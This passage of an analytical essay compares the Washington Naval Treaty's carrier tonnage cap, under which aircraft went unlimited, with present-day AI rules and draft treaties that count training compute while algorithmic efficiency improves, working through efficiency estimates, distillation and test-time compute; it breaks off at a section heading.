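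Other navies used the treaty similarly. Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked *Amagi*'s hull in September 1923 and the battleship *Kaga* replaced her. Britain converted *Courageous* and *Glorious*, two lightly armoured battlecruisers with 15-inch guns, between 1924 and 1930. France converted the unfinished battleship *Béarn*. These five ships and the two American ones made up about 187,000 of the 276,000 declared tons of carriers in service at the end of 1930, or roughly two-thirds.

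The treaty was only partly responsible for that share. Britain had already begun converting large warships into carriers during the First World War, and French pilots had practised landings on *Béarn*'s hull in 1920. The treaty was mostly responsible in the American case, because Congress had refused every other proposal for a large carrier.

### Where the battleship money went

In 1973, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on other weapons, particularly carriers and submarines. The American and Soviet governments were then negotiating over nuclear missiles, and Bull warned that limiting only intercontinental missiles could have a similar effect. Ernest May summarises his argument in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

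Somogyi and Blanton describe one way the treaties could have sped up naval aviation. Navies had already used most of their allowed battleship tonnage, but most of their carrier tonnage was unused, so a navy that wanted to grow had room to do so in carriers.

Japan's search for substitutes for battleships fits Bull's argument best, and the American record fits it less well. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen cruisers and one carrier in its largest naval building act since the conference. The cruisers, at 10,000 tons each, came to 150,000 tons, against 13,800 for the carrier. The Washington Treaty had set no total for cruisers, just as it had set none for aircraft, and the US Navy put far more of its new tonnage into cruisers than into carriers.

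Navies were also interested in carriers before the treaty. Britain laid down *Hermes* in 1918 and Japan laid down *Hōshō* in 1920. The battleship limits helped navies act on an idea they already had.

The treaty left aircraft designers as free as they had been before 1922, so it did not speed up their work. At most, the tonnage cap gave navies a reason to carry more aircraft per ton. Even for that the evidence is weak, because Reeves worked out his deck methods on the *Langley* when the Navy was short of carriers and still had tonnage to spare.

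### Sixty-nine thousand tons

The two conversions used nearly half of the American allowance:

135,000 − (2 × 33,000) = 69,000 tons

This sum excludes the experimental *Langley* and uses the declared weight of the conversions. Had the Navy counted their true weight of about 36,000 tons each, it would have had 63,000 tons left. Goldman considers the excess a violation of the treaty, according to Tangredi.

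With 69,000 tons, the Navy could build two ships of the maximum 27,000 tons and have 15,000 left over. It could instead build three ships of 23,000 tons, four of 17,250 or five of 13,800. Designers began considering small ships almost at once. Shipscribe, a website on ship plans, lists a drawing from April 1923 for a 13,000-ton carrier with six 8-inch guns and a speed of 28 knots. Another, from January 1925, shows a 10,000-ton carrier with four 6-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots. The Navy drew both as examples of what would fit within the treaty tonnage.

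Until 1930 a ship of exactly 10,000 tons did not count as a carrier, so the Navy could have built such ships without using any of its 69,000 tons. Goldman noticed this loophole, but it apparently never occurred to the Navy's leaders, and she concedes that they did not think such a small carrier was feasible. The 1925 drawing shows that the designers at least considered a carrier of that size.

Moffett preferred the five ships of 13,800 tons. With the two conversions, they would have given the Navy seven carriers, which he still thought too few, so he also proposed eight "flying-deck cruisers". Each would have had guns forward and a flight deck over most of the ship behind the bridge, and would have counted as a cruiser. At 10,000 tons each, the eight ships would have just fit within the quarter of American cruiser tonnage that the 1930 treaty allowed to have landing decks.

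The General Board rejected the flying-deck cruiser in 1925 and reconsidered it after the 1930 treaty. The Secretary of the Navy asked Congress for $20 million to build an experimental one, and Congress refused. By the mid-1930s few senior officers thought either the flying-deck cruiser or the 13,800-ton carrier was a good way to take aircraft to sea. The flying-deck cruiser is the clearest example of a design that appealed because of the treaty's categories.

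### What the Navy learned from *Ranger*

Congress authorised only one of the five small carriers, *Ranger*, which entered service in June 1934 at 14,500 tons. By then the General Board had turned to larger ships.

Design studies from those years estimated that an extra 4,000 tons would let a carrier operate fifteen more aircraft, or 3.75 for each extra thousand tons. *Ranger* carried 5.2 aircraft per thousand tons, so by that measure alone the Navy had no reason to build larger ships under a tonnage cap. But in a 1931 letter to the Secretary of the Navy, Moffett wrote that a larger ship could be faster, with more watertight compartments, armour over her machinery and magazines, and more hangar and deck space.

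*Ranger* grew by only 700 tons when both figures are measured the same way. Tangredi treats the fifteen aircraft as the reason the Navy built her at 18,000 tons instead of 13,800, but the 18,000 tons include her fuel, while 13,800 is a standard displacement, which excludes it.

Historians also disagree about how bad a ship she was. Goldman calls her "wholly ineffective" in the Second World War, and Tangredi agrees that her contribution was small. Alvey objects that this judgment is based on very few original documents. Goldman relied on an earlier history by Charles Melhorn, whose only evidence that the Navy was dissatisfied was a letter from 1931. Tangredi uses the same letter, taking it from Moffett's biographer.

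According to wartime records that Alvey examined, the British asked for *Ranger* three times in 1942, and President Roosevelt and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, refused each time. They exaggerated her faults in their replies, but their internal papers on two of the requests show that they would have sent her to the Pacific if necessary. In 1944 the Navy postponed a full modernisation of *Ranger* because the Bureau of Ships warned that the work would delay new carriers. *Wasp* fought in the Pacific, although she was no faster or better protected than *Ranger*.

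Alvey's evidence restores *Ranger*'s reputation as a warship, but the design lesson still holds, because the Navy had stopped wanting ships of her size before the war began.

### The cap or the budget

The table shows how much of its carrier allowance each power had used, based on the declared standard displacement of its ships. The last column adds carriers under construction.

| Power | Carrier cap (tons) | In service, end of 1930 | In service, end of 1936 | In service and building, end of 1936 |
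|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 77,500 (57%) | 80,500 (60%) | 134,800 (100%) |
| British Empire | 135,000 | 115,000 (85%) | 115,000 (85%) | 137,000 (102%) |
| Japan | 81,000 | 61,000 (76%) | 68,000 (84%) | 88,500 (109%) |
| France | 60,000 | 22,000 (37%) | 22,000 (37%) | 22,000 (37%) |
| Italy | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of 1930 the five powers together had used only 59 per cent of their carrier tonnage allowance, so the cap cannot have stopped them from building more carriers in the 1920s. In 1922 the Royal Navy's four carriers in service or under construction came to about 70,000 tons, or 52 per cent of its limit, although Tangredi writes that it was almost at the limit that year. The Royal Navy reached 85 per cent by converting *Courageous* and *Glorious*.

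#### The United States before and after 1933

Andrade describes the US Navy's repeated requests for the rest of its carrier tonnage. In October 1930 the General Board proposed building four more carriers over five years. At 13,800 tons each, they would have used exactly the 55,200 tons that would have remained after a 13,800-ton *Ranger*. In 1931 committees of both houses approved a bill that included one carrier, but Congress adjourned without passing it. That September the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, who saw no need to build up to the treaty limits because no wars were "in sight", discussed the matter with President Hoover. Six days later the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria.

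Money came only under the next president, Roosevelt, who used public works funds in June 1933 to order *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. In March 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised the Navy to build up to its treaty limits.

Tangredi calls the 135,000-ton limit "a godsend" for American naval aviation, because Congress had shown no interest in a carrier fleet of that size and the Navy could now argue that it had to build up to the limit to match the other powers. The argument took more than ten years to work. In 1930 Senator David Walsh asked the Senate to declare that the country intended to build its full allowance by 1936, and the Senate overwhelmingly voted down his resolution.

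Once Congress paid for carriers, the cap began to limit what the Navy could build. *Ranger* and the two *Yorktown*s left it 14,900 tons, and it built *Wasp* at 14,700. The tonnage limit explains her small size better than Tangredi's account, that Congress approved her before *Ranger* had proved inadequate, because the Navy was already building two ships of nearly 20,000 tons. The Navy also had to convert *Langley* into a seaplane tender to make room for her. *Wasp* had little protection below the waterline, and a Japanese submarine sank her in September 1942.

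#### Japan and Britain

The Japanese navy was already short of tonnage when it designed *Ryūjō*, so it kept her very small. Her designers put two hangars on a light hull, which made her unstable and forced the navy to modify her. *Akagi*, *Kaga* and *Ryūjō* were declared at 60,900 tons in total, so retiring *Hōshō* would leave 20,100 tons under the treaty cap. By the usual account, that is why Japan declared its next two carriers, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, at 10,050 tons each. *Sōryū*, which entered service a year after the cap lapsed, displaced nearly 16,000 tons.

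*Ark Royal* would have put Britain slightly over the cap unless it gave up an older carrier. After the cap lapsed at the end of 1936, Britain laid down four 23,000-ton carriers in a single year. This suggests that the cap had been holding the Royal Navy back, but Britain had also begun to rearm, so more money became available at about the same time.

The United States, by contrast, laid down no carrier between April 1936 and September 1939, although there was no cap on total tonnage for most of that time. In their history of American and British carriers, Hone, Friedman and Mandeles also find that both navies were slow to build up their carrier forces after Japan left the treaty system, and that the cost of rearmament particularly hampered the Royal Navy.

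### What historians have concluded

John Kuehn, a naval aviator turned military historian, gives the treaties the most credit. In a review of *Agents of Innovation*, his book about the General Board, Pearlman (2010) writes that Kuehn shows how the Washington Treaty froze battleship construction and yet made the US Navy stronger by 1941. In an interview with the U.S. Naval Institute (2009), Kuehn rejects the familiar story of battleship admirals fighting air admirals. He found that the Navy's leaders held very similar views and that the Navy as an institution valued air power.

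The board's record partly supports him. The board asked for carriers every year after the war, before most politicians cared about them. But it insisted on 8-inch guns for *Lexington* against the advice of the Navy's aviators, and it turned down the flying-deck cruiser when the aviators first proposed it.

In their introduction to the 1994 collection, its editors, Goldstein and Maurer, hold the treaties partly responsible for the failure of Britain and the United States to rearm quickly enough in the 1930s. Political scientists of the 1980s drew a related warning from the treaties, against arms agreements without lasting public support and against relying on public opinion to restrain a rival government that does not answer to it. May lists Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) as one source for this warning.

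That warning fits the American carrier programme in one respect. Voters and Congress kept the United States far below its allowance until 1933, while the Japanese navy used most of its own. The treaty did not necessarily cause the shortfall. Andrade doubts that Congress would have built more without one. He sees the London treaty as a chance to catch up that the United States did not take, and thinks the treaties improved American security on the whole.

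Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) distinguishes arms control that accompanies a political settlement from arms control that deals only with weapons. She puts the Washington agreements of 1922 in the first category because the powers also settled disputes over China and the Pacific. On this view, the treaty's effect on carriers is secondary, and the naval limits depended on a political bargain that Japan abandoned in the 1930s.

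*American and British Aircraft Carrier Development* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 1999) looks mainly at how each navy was organised. The American navy had its own aviation bureau and tested ideas in war college games and fleet exercises. Britain had the early lead but divided control of naval flying between two services. An earlier article, *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987), also covers Japan. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* likewise attributes the Royal Navy's loss of its lead to its command structure and doctrine.

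The difference between the British and American navies is the strongest evidence against any theory that gives the treaty the main role. Both had the same carrier cap, and in 1930 Britain had nearly 50 per cent more carrier tonnage in service, yet American carriers went on to operate far more aircraft per ton. The treaty helps to explain when the first big carriers appeared and why *Ryūjō* and *Wasp* were small, but not why one navy learned more from its carriers than another.

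### Would a limit on aircraft have served the treaty's purposes?

A limit on aircraft would have saved the Washington powers little money, but it might have helped keep their navies in the agreed proportion. A limit of two carrier aircraft per thousand tons, the density designers expected in 1922, would have allowed the United States 270 aircraft under its tonnage cap. The striking power of a full carrier fleet would then have grown only about 1.6 or 1.7 times by 1941, all of it from better aircraft, instead of a little over three times.

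A limit on carrier aircraft would not have affected the land-based bombers that sank *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, but a limit on all naval aircraft would have. If that limit had given the US Navy the 1,000 aircraft Congress authorised in 1926, the battleship ratio would have allowed Japan 600. The six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor had more than 400 aircraft between them, and the flotilla near Saigon had 98 bombers. Together they would have used five-sixths of Japan's allowance, leaving about 100 aircraft for the Philippines, patrols and training.

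Japan could have avoided a limit on naval aircraft by moving its land-based bombers to the army, and Britain and Italy had already placed theirs in separate air forces. To close that gap, the treaty would have had to cover every military aircraft, which meant including countries that were not at Washington. Five governments could control the world's battleships because almost nobody else could build them, but Germany and the Soviet Union could both build bombers. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the naval system was vulnerable because it was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. For aircraft, the powers could not have fixed one fault without fixing the other.

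A limit on aircraft would also have lost its effect sooner than the limit on battleships did. Japan's notice would have ended it along with the rest of the treaty in December 1936. Japan laid down its first new battleship, *Yamato*, in November 1937, and she entered service only in December 1941, so the battleship limit kept having an effect for five years after it expired. By contrast, the G3M bomber was already in production in 1936, and Japan could have built more within months. Japan would still have started with fewer trained crews, which take longer to replace than aircraft.

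An aircraft limit would have helped keep the fleets in balance mainly while the treaty lasted, and only if it also covered armies and air forces. The delegates at Washington reached their agreement on ships in twelve weeks. If they had made that agreement depend on such a limit, they would probably have left with neither.

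## Do today's AI rules cap hardware while software improves?

Some writers on AI policy argue that governments are repeating the choice the delegates made at Washington. They say AI rules count computing hardware while software keeps improving, so the same hardware does more every year, just as the same carrier tonnage did more as aircraft improved.

Current AI laws mostly do not cap hardware. As of December 2026, neither American nor European law limits the computing a company may use to train an AI model. The European Union, California and New York use computing thresholds to decide which companies have extra safety duties. American export controls restrict hardware, but only its sale abroad. Caps exist only in draft treaties, and the most detailed of these would also restrict research on better software. There is good evidence that AI software is improving, although estimates of how fast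 differ by a factor of ten or more.

### What current law counts

Developers train an AI model by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

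The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*. The developer may still sell the model, but must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class because of its abilities or reach, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong there.

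Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left these dates unchanged. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

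The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set seems to have covered how much compute developers had used.

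The EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when very few models had crossed it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July.

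That complaint comes from the growth of training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts, estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. A fixed compute threshold that once covered a few leading models will soon cover many ordinary ones. Better software causes the opposite problem, because it lets a developer build an equally capable model with less compute and stay under the threshold.

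California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Companies above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

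#### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. Under the October 2023 version of the rule, a chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824.

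In the language of the naval treaties, this is a qualitative limit, because it restricts how good each chip is. It does not limit how many chips a country may own, and American companies face no limit of either kind at home. The limit has also changed with politics. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales to China of chips about as fast as the H100 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

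The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far software could make up for poorer hardware. The first version of the rule also limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made the H800, a chip for China with slower connections. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model in 2024, and its engineers rewrote the training software to keep the slow connections from holding up the work. V3 performed about as well as leading American models released some months earlier. By then, the 2023 revision of the rule required a licence to export the H800 to China.

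### Draft treaties that would cap compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that governments ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate systems above 10^21. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, had used roughly 2×10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, so the treaty would have banned a product that millions of people already used.

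Miotti states in his draft that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of algorithmic progress. The draft therefore requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute thresholds, which a new international agency would later adjust. It does not limit research into better algorithms, so it relies on governments lowering the thresholds quickly enough.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building the limit into the hardware, with tamper-proof chips that block computation beyond a set number of operations and a registry that tracks every chip from the factory. They too expect algorithmic progress to outdate any fixed threshold, and suggest an expert panel to revise it.

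#### The MIRI draft of November 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets three lines:

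- above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model;
- above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may carry out further training on an existing model;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval before it trains a new model.

The top threshold is slightly below the compute used to train models already in use in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released free for others to run, took about 5×10^24. They cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for limits below what the signatories already had, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They also cite it as a precedent for governments declaring what they own.

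A developer using more than 10^22 FLOP for a training run would have to hand over all its training code and data for review. Two on-site inspectors, one for the United States and one for China, would each have to approve the run in writing and could check that it used only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could also have the run paused if the model began to show worrying abilities.

The unit needs a careful definition, as the ton did in 1922, because chips can calculate at different levels of precision. A chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to lower precision.

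The draft also controls chips, to make the lines enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The 16-chip limit is consistent with the compute thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so at full speed they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the higher one in two years. Real training would take longer, because it rarely gets much more than half of a chip's rated speed.

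A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a lasting change. This process could be far faster than the Washington Treaty's, which provided for a review after eight years, but it would require two rivals to agree, possibly within a month.

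Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly cut the compute needed to train it, so the draft does not rely on lowering its threshold. The article also covers methods for training across scattered sites and the design of faster chips. A division of the technical body would class each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted.

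Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they defend a ban in this case, arguing that limiting only compute or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other. They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 when it was introduced in 2017. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

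This article would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a training cluster draws a great deal of power and needs chips from a handful of factories, while a new algorithm may start as a few pages of mathematics. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and on the fact that few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. They also acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign anything like the draft.

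### How fast does algorithmic efficiency rise?

Researchers define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model needed 9 units of compute last year and an equally good one needs 3 today, efficiency has tripled. Developers change compute, algorithms and data at once, so researchers have to separate the effects statistically.

Scher and colleagues' figure of a roughly threefold gain in software efficiency per year comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. His team compared more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023 on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range of about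 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six.

Predicting the next word is a narrow test, and leading models get nearly everything right on most harder tests within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, so they could compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65.

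They then related capability to compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute. The last term, b, captures everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor is:

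e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute helps little, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The first two LLaMA generations gave factors of five and four, but LLaMA 3.1 gave 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. With uncertainty included, their estimates range from no improvement to 50 times a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to nine, with a range from three to 40.

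Reasoning models probably push the estimate up. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses much more computing when it answers a question. F leaves out that computing, but the computing raises the test scores. Part of the measured gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computing from training to use.

MIRI published a higher figure, 16 to 60 times a year, in December 2025. It measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an earlier model's abilities. Later developers can copy designs that already work and skip the failed experiments, so they would likely need much less compute. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a rule meant to keep a known dangerous ability out of reach.

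*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) gives reason to doubt that any single number can describe software progress, because the gain depends on how much compute is used. The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000 times over a decade. In the paper's tests, improvements that help equally at every scale together explained a gain of less than about 80 times, leaving a gap of at least 290 times. Much of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale. At a small scale of 10^16 FLOP, all the decade's improvements together might amount to only 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give from better chips.

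Progress may therefore be faster for large training runs than for small ones, and it may come in rare jumps. Ho and colleagues raise the first possibility but say they lacked the data to test it. That possibility matters for compute thresholds because the worry is that abilities now found in very large runs will become available in small ones.

### A fixed line after three years

Suppose a law sets a line at 10^25 FLOP and never changes it. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model trained exactly at the line is:

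F(t) = 10^25 / r^t

The table shows the result after three years. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft would allow outside declared sites, would take at full speed.

| Yearly factor | Basis | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 estimate | 3.7×10^23 | 9 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 4.6×10^22 | 34 days |
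| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.4×10^22 | 10 days |
| 16 | MIRI, low end of catch-up range | 2.4×10^21 | 2 days |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed falls to less than 4 per cent of the line. In the second row, a run that would have needed a large data centre in the first year takes about a month on half a million dollars' worth of chips.

The lower rows are less trustworthy because they assume that efficiency improves as quickly for small runs as for large ones. The 2.4×10^21 FLOP in the last row is about what OpenAI used in 2019 for GPT-2, which had trouble producing a coherent page of text. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the top of MIRI's range, the same formula would give a run of 49 minutes, so such a rate should not be extended for three years without further evidence. The full range from Ho and colleagues gives answers between 8×10^19 FLOP and the original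 10^25.

By the same figures, a developer that held training compute exactly at the threshold would still gain about 0.3 points a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, or 0.9 in three years, which is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Leading models have been improving by 0.55 a year. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the formula attributes about 0.27 points a year to compute, which together with the 0.3 roughly matches the observed total. On these estimates, freezing training compute would remove only about half of the yearly progress.

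The MIRI draft bans training at 10^24 FLOP and above, and requires no approval below 10^22. If research continued as before, a developer could match a model trained at the upper threshold without approval after 4.2 years with threefold annual gains in training efficiency, 2.6 years with sixfold gains, and 1.7 years with 16-fold gains. Those figures are the strongest argument for the draft's restrictions on research, and for reviewing thresholds often if a treaty left research unrestricted.

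Whether the EU should raise or lower its compute threshold as models need less compute depends on the threshold's purpose. If the law is meant to cover whichever models are most advanced, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to cover any model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

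### More compute at the time of use

A developer can also raise a model's performance after training by giving it more computing for each question. The simplest method is to let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent and a reliable check could identify a correct answer, a model that solves a programming problem once in 20 attempts would solve it 92 per cent of the time when given 50. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and many tasks have no reliable check.

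Reasoning models use the extra computing differently. Developers train them to write out long intermediate steps, test them and start again when something fails. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. The small reasoning model o3-mini scores 2.29 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released when it came out in February 2025, scores 2.09.

GPT-5 scores 2.65, and Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI publishes no figures. Epoch thought OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than from making the model larger. It expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because OpenAI was adding computing capacity quickly and would scale up the new kind of training as well. If the estimate is right, a compute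 threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

The European and American thresholds count only the compute used to make a model. The MIRI draft would monitor what chips are doing but would still let people run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that this would work only until running a model could itself cause a catastrophe. They write that governments would then have to control the model's use too, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

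### Training on a stronger model's outputs

The other route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Training the large model already took the heavy computing needed to find good answers, so the small one needs far less to learn them.

DeepSeek gave an example in January 2025. It took small models that other companies had published and trained them further on about 800,000 training samples, mostly worked answers from its own large reasoning model, R1. One with 7 billion parameters scored 56 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics exam. DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly 100 times larger but had no reasoning training, scored 39 per cent.

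A rough calculation shows how little compute this takes. Training uses about six FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take:

6 × (7×10^9) × 800,000 × 5,000 ≈ 1.7×10^20 FLOP

Three passes would still use only a twentieth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A cap would stop anyone from training a stronger teacher above that threshold, but the existing teachers would remain. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them are free to download, so no treaty could recall them. To address this, the draft sets a lower limit for further training on existing models, but that limit only prevents large changes, and distillation can work with small ones.

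Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimates also exclude distilled models, because the compute for the final training run does not include the compute used for the teacher. A developer who is allowed to distil could therefore reach a given level of performance with less compute than they estimate.

Lawmakers have treated the problem unevenly. The EU's total includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, but not the computing used to train the model that generated it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from one above the 10^26 line if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At 2025 rental prices, DeepSeek's small models would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

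## How far does the comparison between aircraft and AI software hold?

The comparison holds well for how negotiators choose what to count, but less well for what happens afterwards. In both cases governments can count large, expensive machines, while the part that improves fastest, aircraft or software, is useful in peacetime and hard to inspect. But aircraft could fight without carriers, whereas AI software needs chips to run, and developers need chips to find better software. A limit on chips would therefore restrain AI software more than the carrier cap restrained aircraft. A direct limit on software would be harder to enforce than one on aircraft, because copying software costs almost nothing.

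### Who has made the argument

Some writers on AI policy think the choice of 1922 is being repeated, but nobody seems to have published the full argument in terms of carriers and aircraft. The closest is a comment in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about whether any technology had advanced suddenly after a pause, once people could use everything they had learned during it.

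One commenter argued that the powers built few ships between the wars while several countries kept improving aircraft, and that after Pearl Harbor the United States built carriers at full speed to fly them. By the commenter's estimate, which counts a small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a fleet carrier, American carrier strength had grown more than eightfold by 1945. The commenter expected a limit on training compute to work the same way, with researchers spending the pause on better algorithms and specialised chips that would all take effect together when it ended.

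Another participant replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties. The record supports this, since the United States laid down no carrier for more than two years after the cap lapsed. The commenter's point about aircraft still holds, because aircraft improved throughout this period.

Published work on AI treaties uses the Washington Treaty differently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats it as a relatively successful precedent for putting numerical limits on technology not yet built. He also writes that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving, but he does not use aircraft to connect the two points. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that the 1922 limits only redirected naval competition, though into heavy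 cruisers and submarines.

### What the two cases share

The case for counting hardware is much the same now as it was in 1921. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward way to verify limits on advanced AI. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their owners to produce logs of chip use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its argument for chip controls on the same contrast that the naval delegates faced: governments can control chips directly, whereas algorithms and data are intangible.

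The dual-use problem is worse for AI than for aircraft because a general-purpose model needs far less conversion for military use than an airliner did in 1922. For example, a model that finds flaws in a company's software so that the company can fix them has already done much of the work needed to attack it.

Expert opinion is less united than it was in December 1921, when the five powers' aviation experts agreed that they could not recommend any limit on aircraft. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think governments could restrict research on algorithms, and have drafted rules for doing so. The experts' interests also look different. Those of 1921 advised against limiting their own services, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow their own field.

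### A ratio and a ceiling

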